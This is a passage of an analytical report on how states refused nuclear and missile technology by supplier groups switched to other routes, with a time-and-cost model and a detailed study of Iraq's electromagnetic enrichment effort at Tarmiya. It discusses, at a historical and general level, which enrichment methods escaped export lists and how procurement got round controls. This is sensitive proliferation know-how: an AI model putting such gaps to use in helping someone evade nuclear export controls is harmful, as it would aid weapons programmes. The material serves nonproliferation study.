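# How states denied nuclear and missile technology switched to other technical routes, and what the switch cost them

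## Supplier denial, the routes to a weapon, and what counts as substitution

Supplier denial occurs when states or firms that could supply a technology refuse to sell it to a particular buyer. The refusal may be based on a law, an agreement among sellers, or political pressure. Governments have relied on supplier denial since the 1970s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. They coordinate it mainly through two groups of exporting states, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

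Buyers refused one technology have often switched to another. Pakistan, unable to complete its purchase of a plant for extracting plutonium, enriched uranium instead. Governments that could not get modern missiles have modified old ones to fly farther. In such cases, the refusal may have delayed the buyer by several years or only raised its costs. Telling which requires knowing what other routes existed, how far supplier controls covered them, and whether the refusal caused the switch.

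### Plutonium and enriched uranium

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, which sustains the explosive chain reaction. The two kinds that matter are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and each has its own route, meaning a complete technical way to reach the goal.

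Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. A state on this route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and a reactor is hard to hide. Reprocessing is the easier of the two to manage alone. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a set of case studies of nuclear procurement, judges that enrichment has generally required more foreign help than reprocessing.

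The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) and is the usual fuel of power reactors. At 20 percent or more it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons programmes aim for well above 20 percent. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment generally has to exploit tiny physical differences, mainly in mass. The main methods differ widely in the plant, power and skill they need.

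Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium in gas form through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. Each pass separates very little, so a plant repeats the step many times, using hundreds or thousands of large compressors. The plants are therefore large and expensive, and they use a lot of electricity.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins gas so fast that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. Each machine separates far more per pass than a diffusion stage does, and a plant can be small. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. But centrifuges are hard to manufacture. American physicists tried them during the Second World War and failed because they lacked reliable high-speed bearings. Albright reports that,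 four decades later, the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge programme concluded that Iraqi industry could not make the parts of a modern Western machine accurately enough.

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends the beam with a magnet. The lighter particles curve slightly more tightly and land in a different place. The American wartime machines, called calutrons, each produced very little, used a great deal of power and needed constant attention from operators. After the war the United States gave up the method for large-scale enrichment because diffusion was cheaper. But the principle was old and public, and much of the equipment was standard in heavy electrical engineering.

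Suppliers' fears depended on which of these methods they thought a poorer country could manage. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass 1983), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the postwar assumption that diffusion was the only practical way to enrich uranium and that only the richest industrial countries could afford it. People who worried about proliferation therefore worried about plutonium. By the early 1980s, newer methods had brought enrichment within reach of smaller and poorer states, but the suppliers' first rules reflected the old assumption.

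### What the suppliers controlled, and when

The first common list grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty's members may supply nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion. The treaty does not define that equipment. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The IAEA published the resulting list in September 1974 in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The list covers reactors and their main parts, heavy water, high-purity graphite,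 plants for reprocessing and for making fuel, and equipment for separating uranium isotopes.

Diplomats call this the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. Buyers could still get listed items if they accepted inspections, but a buyer who wanted a weapon could not easily accept them, so for that buyer the condition worked much like a refusal.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. In response, the United States called together the main exporters, including France, which had stayed outside the NPT, and they formed what became the NSG. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the group based on British archives, its members agreed on most of their rules by late 1975 but decided to publish them only in September 1977. The IAEA published them in February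 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Suppliers would require safeguards, physical protection and a promise from the recipient government not to make any nuclear explosive. They would also "exercise restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing plants, which is the closest the guidelines come to denial.

The 1978 guidelines had two gaps. First, they required safeguards only on the goods sold and on certain plants derived from them. Several members wanted to require safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country ("full-scope safeguards"), but France would not agree. So a country outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, could in principle have inspectors at an imported plant and none at a home-built one. Second, the guidelines left out dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that are also useful in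 a nuclear plant. The members had discussed these "grey areas" without settling anything, and after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

Missile export controls came later than nuclear ones. *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, by Chatelus, dates the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to 1987. Its rules are closer to outright denial than the nuclear rules are. Members strongly presume that they will refuse to export complete missiles above a certain capability and their major subsystems, and they do not export the means of producing them at all. For propellants, materials and smaller components, they consider the end use and ask for assurances.

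The NSG had no nuclear dual-use list until after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. According to the NSG's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000), a large part of Iraq's effort had consisted of buying dual-use goods not covered by the guidelines and using them to build trigger-list items. In 1992, at Warsaw, the group adopted a dual-use list of 67 categories, by the count in NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The list included machine tools and lasers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Members also finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France had come to accept this condition and had decided in 1991 to join the NPT, which it did in August 1992.

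### Why a list leaves other routes open

The 1974 text's entry on enrichment is a single line that names no method. It covers equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium". Read literally, that includes equipment for diffusion, centrifuges and EMIS, so a buyer who switched from one method to another would still have needed listed equipment, such as a complete calutron.

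Hardly anyone buys a complete calutron. An exporter gets an order for a pump, a magnet or a power supply, and has to decide whether it was especially designed for separating isotopes. The 1974 text gave almost no guidance on this. Its explanatory annex identified two specific pieces of equipment for reprocessing, but for enrichment it only repeated the general phrase and added that this meant the major items.

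The committee filled in the detail over the next twenty years. According to a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2000), it added a few specific items of enrichment equipment in December 1978, detailed entries on centrifuges in February 1984, and detailed entries on diffusion in February 1990. It did not list equipment for electromagnetic separation until April 1994, when it also added lists for laser, chemical and aerodynamic methods in what it describes as the largest expansion of the enrichment section up to then. For both centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, the detailed list came years after the method was first used. Pakistan, on Stewart's account, had working centrifuges by 1978. The calutron, an electromagnetic separator, dates from the 1940s, and inspectors had already found and dismantled Iraq's version by 1994.

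Controls came late even though the British government saw part of the problem early. By 1976 it knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices used in centrifuge plants and in everyday equipment such as lifts. No multilateral nuclear list covered inverters, and the NSG soon stopped meeting, so Britain could not raise the matter there. It asked manufacturers to hold back, decided in autumn 1978 to put inverters under its own export controls, and then approached other governments individually, five that it believed had makers of such equipment and six that it thought might. In 1981 it proposed common controls on centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee. The detailed centrifuge entries came out in 1984, some eight years after the first warning.

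A control list broad enough to cover every route to a weapon would cover a fair part of ordinary engineering. Stewart quotes a British official of the time on the dilemma. A government that treats every export of useful goods as suspicious badly hurts its own industry, but if it accepts every plausible explanation, some goods end up in a weapons programme. Any list is a compromise between those two risks, and countries with different industries to protect have to agree on it by consensus.

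Thresholds produce a similar gap on a smaller scale. The 1974 list covered graphite for reactors only above a stated purity and quantity. This was reasonable, because less pure graphite is an ordinary industrial material, but such a threshold also shows buyers which poorer grade they can still get. Later "catch-all" clauses let a government stop an unlisted export if it suspects the end use. Chatelus reads them partly as a way to deal with items just below a threshold and with technology that changes faster than the negotiations. These clauses help, but they depend on an official already suspecting something, and no official did when the method was one nobody expected.

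Under the 1978 guidelines, a buyer of an enrichment or reprocessing plant was supposed to accept safeguards on later plants of the same type as well, where "type" meant "the same or similar physical or chemical processes". The rule therefore covered copies of the imported plant, but a buyer that switched to a different process did not have to accept safeguards on the new plant unless some other agreement required them.

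Which technologies officials focus on matters as much as what the control lists say. The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, concentrated on reprocessing at home and abroad. According to Stewart, its diplomatic campaign over Pakistan also focused on reprocessing technology, while Pakistan was putting its effort into enrichment. Revising the control lists would not have corrected this mismatch.

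### What substitution is

In this report, substitution means using a different route, a poorer material or an older design to reach the same goal because suppliers have denied the preferred option.

a) Another route. The programme drops the plutonium path for enriched uranium, say, or one enrichment method for another. This is the most drastic form, because little of the earlier investment carries over: the plants differ, and so do the specialists.

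b) A poorer material or component. The route stays the same and something in it gets worse. A centrifuge made of weaker metal has to spin more slowly, so the programme needs more centrifuges for the same output.

c) An older design. Engineers go back to a generation of equipment that they can obtain, understand or copy. Many states have built missiles from the Scud, a Soviet type whose first versions date from the 1950s.

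Several other responses to a refusal look similar from a distance, and mixing them up spoils any estimate of what denial does.

Evasion means getting the denied item itself, through another seller or under a false description. The buyer ends up with the same goods after paying some commission and going to some trouble. To counter this, NSG members have since 1992 told one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and a member is supposed to consult the refusing government before approving the same sale. This works well against a buyer who tries another supplier, but not against one who no longer wants the item.

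Indigenous production means making the denied item at home. It counts as substitution only if the home-made item differs from the one the buyer wanted. The line is blurry in practice because home-made versions are often worse, at least at first. Once the programme settles for the worse version, the case falls under form (b).

A buyer can also give up. Libya bought centrifuge parts and drawings from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Britain and the United States then persuaded it to dismantle its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Partial surrender is harder to spot. A state that accepts a missile with a much shorter range than it wanted has lowered its goal, and it would be wrong to record this as a successful workaround. The definition includes the words "the same goal" to exclude such cases.

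A programme can substitute, evade export controls and buy uncontrolled goods in the same year. Pakistan substituted when it changed its main route, but it also bought heavily abroad for the new one. According to Albright, Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that the programme had depended mainly on purchases through off-shore companies, at commissions of 15 to 25 percent. Some of Pakistan's foreign purchases evaded export controls, and others were of goods that no control list yet covered. The label "substitution" therefore describes a particular decision and means little when applied to a country's whole programme.

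### Two hard examples

The definition requires that a state switched routes because a supplier refused to sell, which is hard to establish. Programmes change course for many reasons, and the refusal may only be the one that was documented.

Iraq planned to make plutonium covertly with Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, Iraq failed to buy a replacement, and its programme turned to enriched uranium, with EMIS as a leading method. The air attack was not supplier denial, and Albright dates the start of Iraq's secret HEU effort to the same year, so it is hard to treat refusals to sell as the main cause of the initial move to enrichment. They probably mattered more afterwards. If a supplier had sold Iraq another suitable reactor, the plutonium route might have stayed open and enrichment might have remained secondary. Iraq's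 switch meets the test for substitution, but only if the attack is counted as a separate cause.

Pakistan fails a simple version of the test because its centrifuge work began before France, under American pressure, withdrew from a contract for a reprocessing plant. Stewart says France told Pakistan of its decision in March 1977, while many histories put the final break in 1978. Khan, who had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands, passed on centrifuge designs in 1974 and was back in Pakistan to run the programme in 1975. Wood and colleagues point to India's nuclear test as the spur. The French withdrawal cannot have started a project that was already two years old. It may have turned a parallel project into the main one, which is a more believable claim. It is also plausible that Pakistan saw the refusal coming and that the threat of denial prompted the centrifuge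 work. The dates can't settle this, and it would take evidence about what Pakistani officials expected in 1974 and 1975.

In both countries, then, denial was one cause among several, alongside a bombing in one and a rival's nuclear test in the other. The effect of the suppliers' refusal depends on what the buyer would have done with a willing seller. Without considering that, we can't attribute the whole cost of the new route to the refusal, or dismiss the refusal because the new route worked.

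## When a poorer method costs time and when it costs only money

A state that switches to a poorer method may finish later, pay more, or both. Ellis (2001) treats these as separate effects in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, an article on states such as North Korea that develop missiles and then sell them. Ellis writes that the usual policy tools may in some cases slow a programme, or make it more expensive or politically damaging. The extra cost is usually easier to see than the delay, but a programme that cost more did not necessarily take longer.

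### Four kinds of cost

Calendar delay is the date on which the programme reached its goal with the substitute, or would have reached it, minus the date on which it would have reached the same goal without the denial. The second date, known as the baseline, is always an estimate because the denial did happen. The delay may be several years, zero, or even negative if the substitute turns out to be quicker.

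Efficiency loss is the extra money, power, labour or material that the substitute needs to produce the same result. A programme that uses four times the electricity but finishes on the same day has a large efficiency loss but no calendar delay.

*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models an imaginary state's weapons project as about 200 linked tasks, in order to find where outsiders could delay it most. The state could choose among three ways of enriching uranium. If it sped up every task as far as possible, the centrifuge route took about 196 weeks and cost $108 million. The other two routes each took 192 weeks. Gaseous diffusion cost $318 million, and aerodynamic separation, which sends the gas round tight curves at high speed, cost $258 million. The costs are fictitious, so the ratios are no guide to real plants. But in this model, if a state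 lost access to centrifuges and had enough money, it could switch to diffusion, pay about three times as much and have its uranium four weeks sooner.

The substitute may also yield a poorer product, such as a heavier warhead or a less accurate or less reliable missile. This loss is awkward to record because it can be hard to distinguish from a lowered goal, which does not count as substitution. A missile that is less accurate but still reaches the intended city arguably meets the same goal.

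Finally, switching routes can make a programme easier or harder for outsiders to detect. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) collects declassified papers from 1960 in which the commission's staff and its contractor Union Carbide compared the routes. They judged a reactor hard to hide. A small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power and a modest building, whereas a diffusion plant would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of megawatts. So a denial that pushes a state from reactors to centrifuges may make its programme harder to find, while one that pushes it from centrifuges to diffusion should make it easier to find. Detection can delay the programme if it leads to inspections or bombing.

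### A simple model of output

For any method that relies on many similar machines, two lines of arithmetic cover most of what matters:

time to the goal = set-up time + (quantity needed ÷ yearly output)

yearly output = number of units × output per unit × share of time working

Set-up time covers everything before production starts, such as research, construction and training. The three factors in the second line multiply, so a programme can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. For example, twice as many machines, each yielding half as much, give the same total. Leaving machines idle half the time reduces output as much as halving their yield.

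Published estimates of how quickly Iran could make material for a bomb use this arithmetic. In one, Iran Watch took Iran's known centrifuges, assigned each type an output based on past performance or set below its nominal figure, and assumed that they ran continuously. It called the result a minimum theoretical time, which is fair because continuous running sets the last factor at 100 percent, a level a real plant would struggle to sustain.

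The formula uses a fixed number of units, but a programme that is still building its plant has more of them every month. As an invented example, suppose the goal is 20 kilograms of material and a factory makes 1,000 units a year at a steady pace. Set-up time is zero, and each unit starts work as soon as it leaves the factory and never breaks down.

With good units, which each yield 20 grams a year, the programme stops building at 1,000. It has an average of 500 units running during the first year and collects 10 kilograms. After that, 1,000 units yield 20 kilograms a year, so the programme collects the other 10 kilograms in six months and reaches its goal after 1.5 years.

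Now a supplier refuses something essential, and the programme has to build substitute units that each yield 5 grams a year. It keeps the factory running and has 2.5 kilograms after one year, 10 after two, and the full 20 after about 2.8 years, by which time it has built some 2,800 units. The fourfold loss of efficiency has delayed the programme by 1.3 years.

The delay changes if the factory is larger, or if something limits the number of units:

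| Units | Factory output per year | Limit on number | Goal reached after | Units built | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (20 g a year) | 1,000 | stops at 1,000 | 1.5 years | 1,000 | none |
| Substitute (5 g a year) | 1,000 | none | 2.8 years | about 2,800 | 1.3 years |
| Substitute (5 g a year) | 2,000 | none | 2 years | 4,000 | 0.5 years |
| Substitute (5 g a year) | 1,000 | no more than 1,000 | 4.5 years | 1,000 | 3 years |

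Producing 20 kilograms at 5 grams per unit per year takes 4,000 unit-years, however the programme arranges them, compared with 1,000 for good units. If both kinds need the same power and staff, running costs are four times as high in all three substitute cases, but the delay ranges from half a year to three years. Knowing that a substitute is exactly four times worse is therefore not enough to work out how late it will be.

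The delay in the second row is smaller than a fourfold loss might suggest because the stock of machines keeps growing. In twice the time, the factory builds twice as many machines, and each has run for twice as long on average, so total output is four times as large. Machines that are four times worse therefore only double the time if building is continuous. Good machines would have taken 1.4 years if the factory had not stopped at 1,000. Doubling the factory saves the substitute programme ten months, but the programme must pay for the larger factory and about 1,200 more machines.

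Set-up time can make the substitute faster than the good units. Suppose the good units need two years of preparation, because the engineers have never worked with anything like them, and the substitute needs only six months. The good units then reach the goal after 3.5 years and the substitute after 3.3, so the refusal has pushed the programme on to a wasteful method that finishes about two months earlier. Older and cruder methods may well have this advantage, since more people know how to make them work.

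### What stops a programme from simply building more

The bottom row of the table is the case a supplier hopes for. Some limit keeps the number of units down, so the poor output of each one directly delays the program by years.

The speed of building may be limited by factory capacity, the electricity supply, the number of people trained to run the machines, or the supply of imported parts, which suppliers can affect most directly. For example, Iran obtained carbon fibre illicitly for its advanced centrifuges, but its attempts to buy it abroad often failed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that tracks Iran's programme. The institute thought it unlikely that Iran could smuggle in enough to sustain production of 60 centrifuges a day, but that it could probably get enough for many thousands of machines. On this account, the controls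 slowed building but still allowed a large plant. Iran was evading the controls rather than switching to another method, but a shortage of imported parts limits the speed of building in either case.

A substitute therefore helps a programme most when it avoids the scarce item. If the poorer machine uses an ordinary metal and the better one needs imported fibre, the programme can build as many of the poorer machines as it can pay for and operate. If both need the same imported part, the programme can't make up for poor performance by building more machines, because the shortage also limits how many it can build.

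Extra spending also saves less time as a project gets faster. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways for a state to finish sooner: it can choose a quicker production technology that uses more of its limited resources, or it can put extra resources into the tasks that are delaying the project. But *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005), which treats the problem more abstractly, gives every task a minimum duration that spending cannot reduce. Once the important tasks have reached that minimum, more money does not make the programme faster.

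### The critical path

So far the goal has been a quantity of material, but a weapon also requires a design, a workshop and usually a missile or aircraft to carry it. A state that wants one works on many of these at once. The critical path is the sequence of dependent tasks that takes longest, and it determines when the whole programme finishes. Tasks off this path have slack, meaning they can be delayed by a certain amount without holding up the programme.

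The 2009 paper by Brown and colleagues includes an example with six tasks. Five of them lie on the critical path and take four weeks each. The sixth runs alongside, takes twelve weeks and has two weeks of slack. A two-week delay to any of the five makes the project finish two weeks late, while the same delay to the sixth doesn't affect the finish date. But if an outsider can delay the sixth by six weeks, the slack absorbs only two of them and the project finishes four weeks late. So it isn't quite enough to ask whether a denied item was on the critical path, because a large enough delay elsewhere can create a new one.

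In the full model, the imaginary state has enriched uranium at about week 192 and finishes its first weapons after 260 weeks. If the state buys the uranium ready-made instead of enriching it, the project takes 208 weeks, a saving of one year out of five. The state still needs about 140 weeks of other preparation before it can use the material, work that runs alongside enrichment in the full model, and then another 68 weeks to finish the weapons.

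If the other preparation had instead taken 250 weeks, the uranium would have sat in storage from week 192, and a refusal that slowed enrichment by a year would not have delayed the project.

The team also tested how well the state could escape a deliberate setback. When outsiders delayed two well-chosen tasks without the state noticing, the project went from 260 weeks to 356. When the state foresaw the delays and could change its enrichment method and move its money around, the project still took 348 weeks, a recovery of eight weeks out of 96. That small recovery depends largely on a modelling choice. To prevent the state from avoiding the setback by switching, the team counted delaying a task in each of the three enrichment methods as a single delay, on the assumption that outsiders would know by then which method the state had picked. Real suppliers have often lacked that knowledge, as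 the late listing of electromagnetic equipment suggests, so the eight weeks are a fair guide only to denial by suppliers who already know the buyer's route.

Estimates for real countries often cover only part of the path to a weapon. While the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was being negotiated, the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran needed about two months to make enough material for a first bomb, and reported that negotiators were discussing limits that would raise this to between six and twelve months. Iran would have needed more time to build a device, or a warhead that fits a missile. Longer enrichment delays a finished weapon only if that other work cannot be done in the meantime.

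The argument over Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's centrifuges, was partly about this point. Stuxnet was sabotage rather than supplier denial, but it raises the same measurement problem. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of its impact circumstantial and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. According to Firstpost, she reasoned that an attack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade material, but Iran was not on the brink of that in 2009 or 2010. The Cato Institute adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This growth rules out a lasting halt, but estimating how much larger the stock would have been without the worm requires a baseline.

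### Three baselines

Suppose a programme got its 20 kilograms after 4.5 years, and a historian wants to know how much a supplier's refusal delayed it.

Under the contract that the supplier cancelled, a plant was to produce the material after 1.5 years. Measured against that schedule, the refusal caused a three-year delay. This baseline is the easiest to document because the schedule is in the contract. But it tends to overstate the delay, since contract schedules usually leave little room for the mistakes and shortages that hold up large projects even when every supplier cooperates.

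Next, the historian finds that the same managers usually brought the equipment they could import into use 18 months late. If the contract had been honoured, they would probably have had the material after three years, which reduces the estimated delay to 1.5 years. This comparison is fairer, but it rests on an unreliable kind of judgement about what a particular organisation could do. In 1964, Union Carbide's analysts estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to get enough uranium for a weapon from a small centrifuge plant, or five if it had some knowledge of American work. For countries with more limited industry, the figures were nine and seven. Keeping the knowledge secret would therefore have delayed the two groups by three years and two years. But according to documents at the National Security Archive, the company's 1960 estimates for the same two groups were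 five years and 6.5 years. Its estimates had changed in four years by about as much as the delay it expected from secrecy.

The historian then learns that the missile was not ready until the fifth year, six months after the material. A cooperative supplier would have made the material available earlier, but the missile would have been finished no sooner. The refusal therefore did not delay a usable weapon, though it may still have cost a great deal of money.

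All three answers can be correct, because they answer different questions. The contract and management baselines concern the date of the material, and the last concerns the date of the weapon. The last can understate the delay the refusal caused. Managers who know that the material will be late have little reason to hurry the missile, and may move its engineers to the enrichment plant. The missile is then late partly because of the refusal, and a calculation that takes its date as given leaves out that part of the delay. To rule this out, the historian would need to know when the missile team fell behind and whether it was still trying to meet the original date.

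## Iraq's turn to electromagnetic separation

The schedule and output of Iraq's electromagnetic separators are unusually well documented for a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a United Nations mandate seized thousands of pages of records, including the monthly progress reports on the separators. Albright, who had taken part in the inspections, compares those reports with Iraq's plans in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). His figures make it possible to estimate how much time and money Iraq spent on the method.

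### The loss of Osirak

In the 1970s Iraq tried to buy a natural-uranium reactor from Canada and from France. Albright reports that both attempts failed, partly because suppliers tightened their export controls after India's 1974 nuclear test. Iraq instead bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976. Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, writes that France insisted on Osirak in place of a heavy-water plant, which would have been better at producing plutonium. Suppliers had therefore steered Iraq towards a poorer source of plutonium several years before Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

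The bombing came shortly before the reactor was due to start. It cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, an article by two members of the inspection teams (Davis and Kay 1992). Iraq's leaders then decided to replace the reactor, by buying or building another, and to learn to enrich uranium.

The reactor project soon stalled. Nobody would sell Iraq a replacement, and its talks with France on rebuilding Osirak broke down, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). In 1984 or 1985 Iraq began to design a heavy-water reactor, Project 182, which could have made about 8 to 10 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. It also asked companies in several countries about putting a reactor underground. Russian planners projected huge costs, and a foreign firm advised that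 intelligence agencies would probably detect the reactor anyway. Iraq let Project 182 lapse at the design stage in 1988 because it lacked heavy water and the enrichment programme needed the same experts and workshops.

Iraq therefore kept pursuing the plutonium route for seven years after the bombing. It gave the route up partly because the alternative had grown large enough to compete with it for engineers.

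Iraqi officials blamed the attack for the switch. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the enrichment programme, told inspectors that the bombing had been a good catalyst and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. But he had a grievance, and also complained to Davis and Kay that nobody had punished Israel or compensated Iraq. He told them that Iraq had a second motive for pursuing enrichment, which was to gain industries and trained people that it could use for other things.

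Iraq was interested in EMIS before the 1981 bombing. Iraqi documents show work on related subjects in the 1970s, and Gsponer (1995) writes that he learned in 1979 of Iraqi interest in an industrial-scale EMIS plant, though that is his own account. The scale of the effort changed in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, dates the start of a clandestine weapons programme to September 1981, three months after the attack. The programme had its own staff, ample funds and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein.

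### The evaluation of 1981

In an EMIS machine, a magnet bends the paths of the two uranium isotopes by slightly different amounts, so they land in separate collectors. The paths lie close together because the isotopes' masses differ by only about 1.3 percent. The beams also tend to spread, which limits how much one machine can process.

An electromagnetic separator works in batches. Operators have to stop it and empty the collectors before each new run, so its yearly output depends heavily on the share of time it spends collecting uranium.

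Iraqi scientists finished comparing enrichment methods in the second half of 1981. They ranked EMIS first and gaseous diffusion second, and they thought centrifuges too difficult for Iraq at that time. Albright gives their reasons for preferring EMIS. The open literature covered it well, since the United States had declassified much of the work on its wartime calutrons. The basic scientific problems looked straightforward. Iraq could make the main equipment for prototypes itself, and the uranium compound the machines needed was fairly easy to produce and handle. Each separator ran independently, so a breakdown in one would not stop the others. The main equipment and software did not appear on export control lists.

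Iraq's circumstances also favored EMIS. The method uses large, stationary equipment, which suited engineers with little experience making precise, fast-moving parts. Davis and Kay point to Iraq's cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time. Jaffar's work with accelerators and magnets in Europe probably influenced his recommendation.

The evaluators also listed drawbacks. EMIS was expensive, took a lot of labour and used uranium inefficiently. A government with oil revenue and idle dams could tolerate these drawbacks, and Iraq hoped to reduce the labour by using computers to control the machines. The most serious drawback turned out to be the long period of research and development EMIS would need before it produced much.

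Because export controls figured in the evaluation, this choice is a clearer case of substitution than the move away from plutonium. Diffusion was commercially proven, but it needed many parts that suppliers controlled and Iraq could not make. Iraqi officials told inspectors that export controls and voluntary refusals by several suppliers had also kept Iraq from getting critical instruments for a small laser enrichment project. Even so, the scientists might have picked EMIS if every supplier had been willing to sell diffusion parts, because they lacked the know-how for diffusion and found its uranium gas hard to handle.

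Iraq still had to buy or make the equipment that no list controlled. The Institute for Science and International Security's *EMIS Procurement* (2003) describes how the programme depended heavily on imports, because Iraq at first could not make most of the equipment in the numbers a plant would need. Its engineers accepted second-best graphite and copied foreign power supplies. They had more trouble with the soft iron for the magnets. The production plant needed about 10,000 tonnes, and an Iraqi foundry could not make the right kind until June 1990.

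Iraq was able to hide its EMIS programme, despite the power it required, because hardly anyone abroad was looking for it. Davis and Kay describe a 175-megawatt substation at the production plant, compared with about four megawatts for a small centrifuge plant. They call the failure to look for EMIS a major error by national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts, some of whom still found the idea hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme. During the war, a pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the plant's largest building. The site's importance became clear only when reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building.

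### Plans and results at Tarmiya

Iraq's first separator, a small experimental machine, did not separate uranium until January 1986, more than four years after Iraq decided to pursue EMIS. Larger test machines at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988. By then Iraq had already hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Starting construction before the test machines had been shown to work saved time in theory, but it committed Iraq to equipment it did not yet know how to run.

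Tarmiya was to hold 90 separators. Seventy large ones would enrich natural uranium to about 18 percent uranium-235, and twenty smaller ones would enrich that product to 93 percent, which is weapon grade. Under a September 1987 plan, all the machines would be running by about January 1993, and by then the plant would have produced its first 15 kilograms, the quantity Iraq had set as its goal. After that it would make nearly 13 kilograms a year.

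The planners also worked out a faster schedule. If the large machines started with low-enriched uranium instead of natural uranium, the first 15 kilograms would be ready by about August 1991, close to the government's target date for a first weapon. Iraq already had a suitable stock from Italy, but it was under safeguards and Iraq did not divert it. Iraq then looked for uranium free of safeguards. By its own account, it approached Brazil around the end of 1989 and Brazil declined. On Iraq's own figures, doing without low-enriched uranium would have delayed the first 15 kilograms by some 17 months. This is one of the few points in the programme where the planners themselves estimated the delay from a missing import.

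Both schedules assumed that Iraq could install the machines on time. Albright sets an installation plan from late 1988 or early 1989 against the position in January 1991, when the bombing campaign of the Gulf War began:

| Machines at Tarmiya | Planned completion | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 large separators | February 1990 | 8 in place, the last of them since September 1990 |
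| Next 17 large separators | December 1990 | work under way since July 1990, none in place |
| Last 46 large separators | February 1993 | not started |
| 20 small separators | in step with the large ones | work under way on the first 5, none in place |

The Tarmiya plant was at least six to twelve months late. Some of the delay in the last few months was unrelated to EMIS. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq moved many of the plant's engineers to a more urgent project. A United Nations embargo also abruptly ended the Yugoslav firm's work when almost all the buildings were complete.

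The machines that did run performed badly. In 1990, their third year of operation, three test separators at Tuwaitha collected about 360 grams of uranium enriched to about 7 percent, as much as they would have collected by running at design strength 15 percent of the time. At Tarmiya, the best month was November 1990, when the eight large separators yielded about 150 grams enriched to 4 percent. The whole EMIS programme made about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and almost no HEU.

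The only HEU produced, 7.3 grams, came from a single test machine in 1989. Its operators had improved the separation by sacrificing nearly all the output. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the competing diffusion project, told Albright that this was partly a trick to quiet Jaffar's critics. His account deserves some caution because he was a rival, but it fits the production records, which show HEU only in that period.

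### How far the output fell short

At design performance, eight large separators would have collected about 115 grams of uranium-235 in a month. The 150 grams they actually produced in November 1990, at 4 percent, contained 6 grams. That is about 5 percent of the design figure, or 0.75 grams for each machine. For all seventy machines at the same rate:

70 machines × 0.75 grams × 12 months = 630 grams of uranium-235 a year

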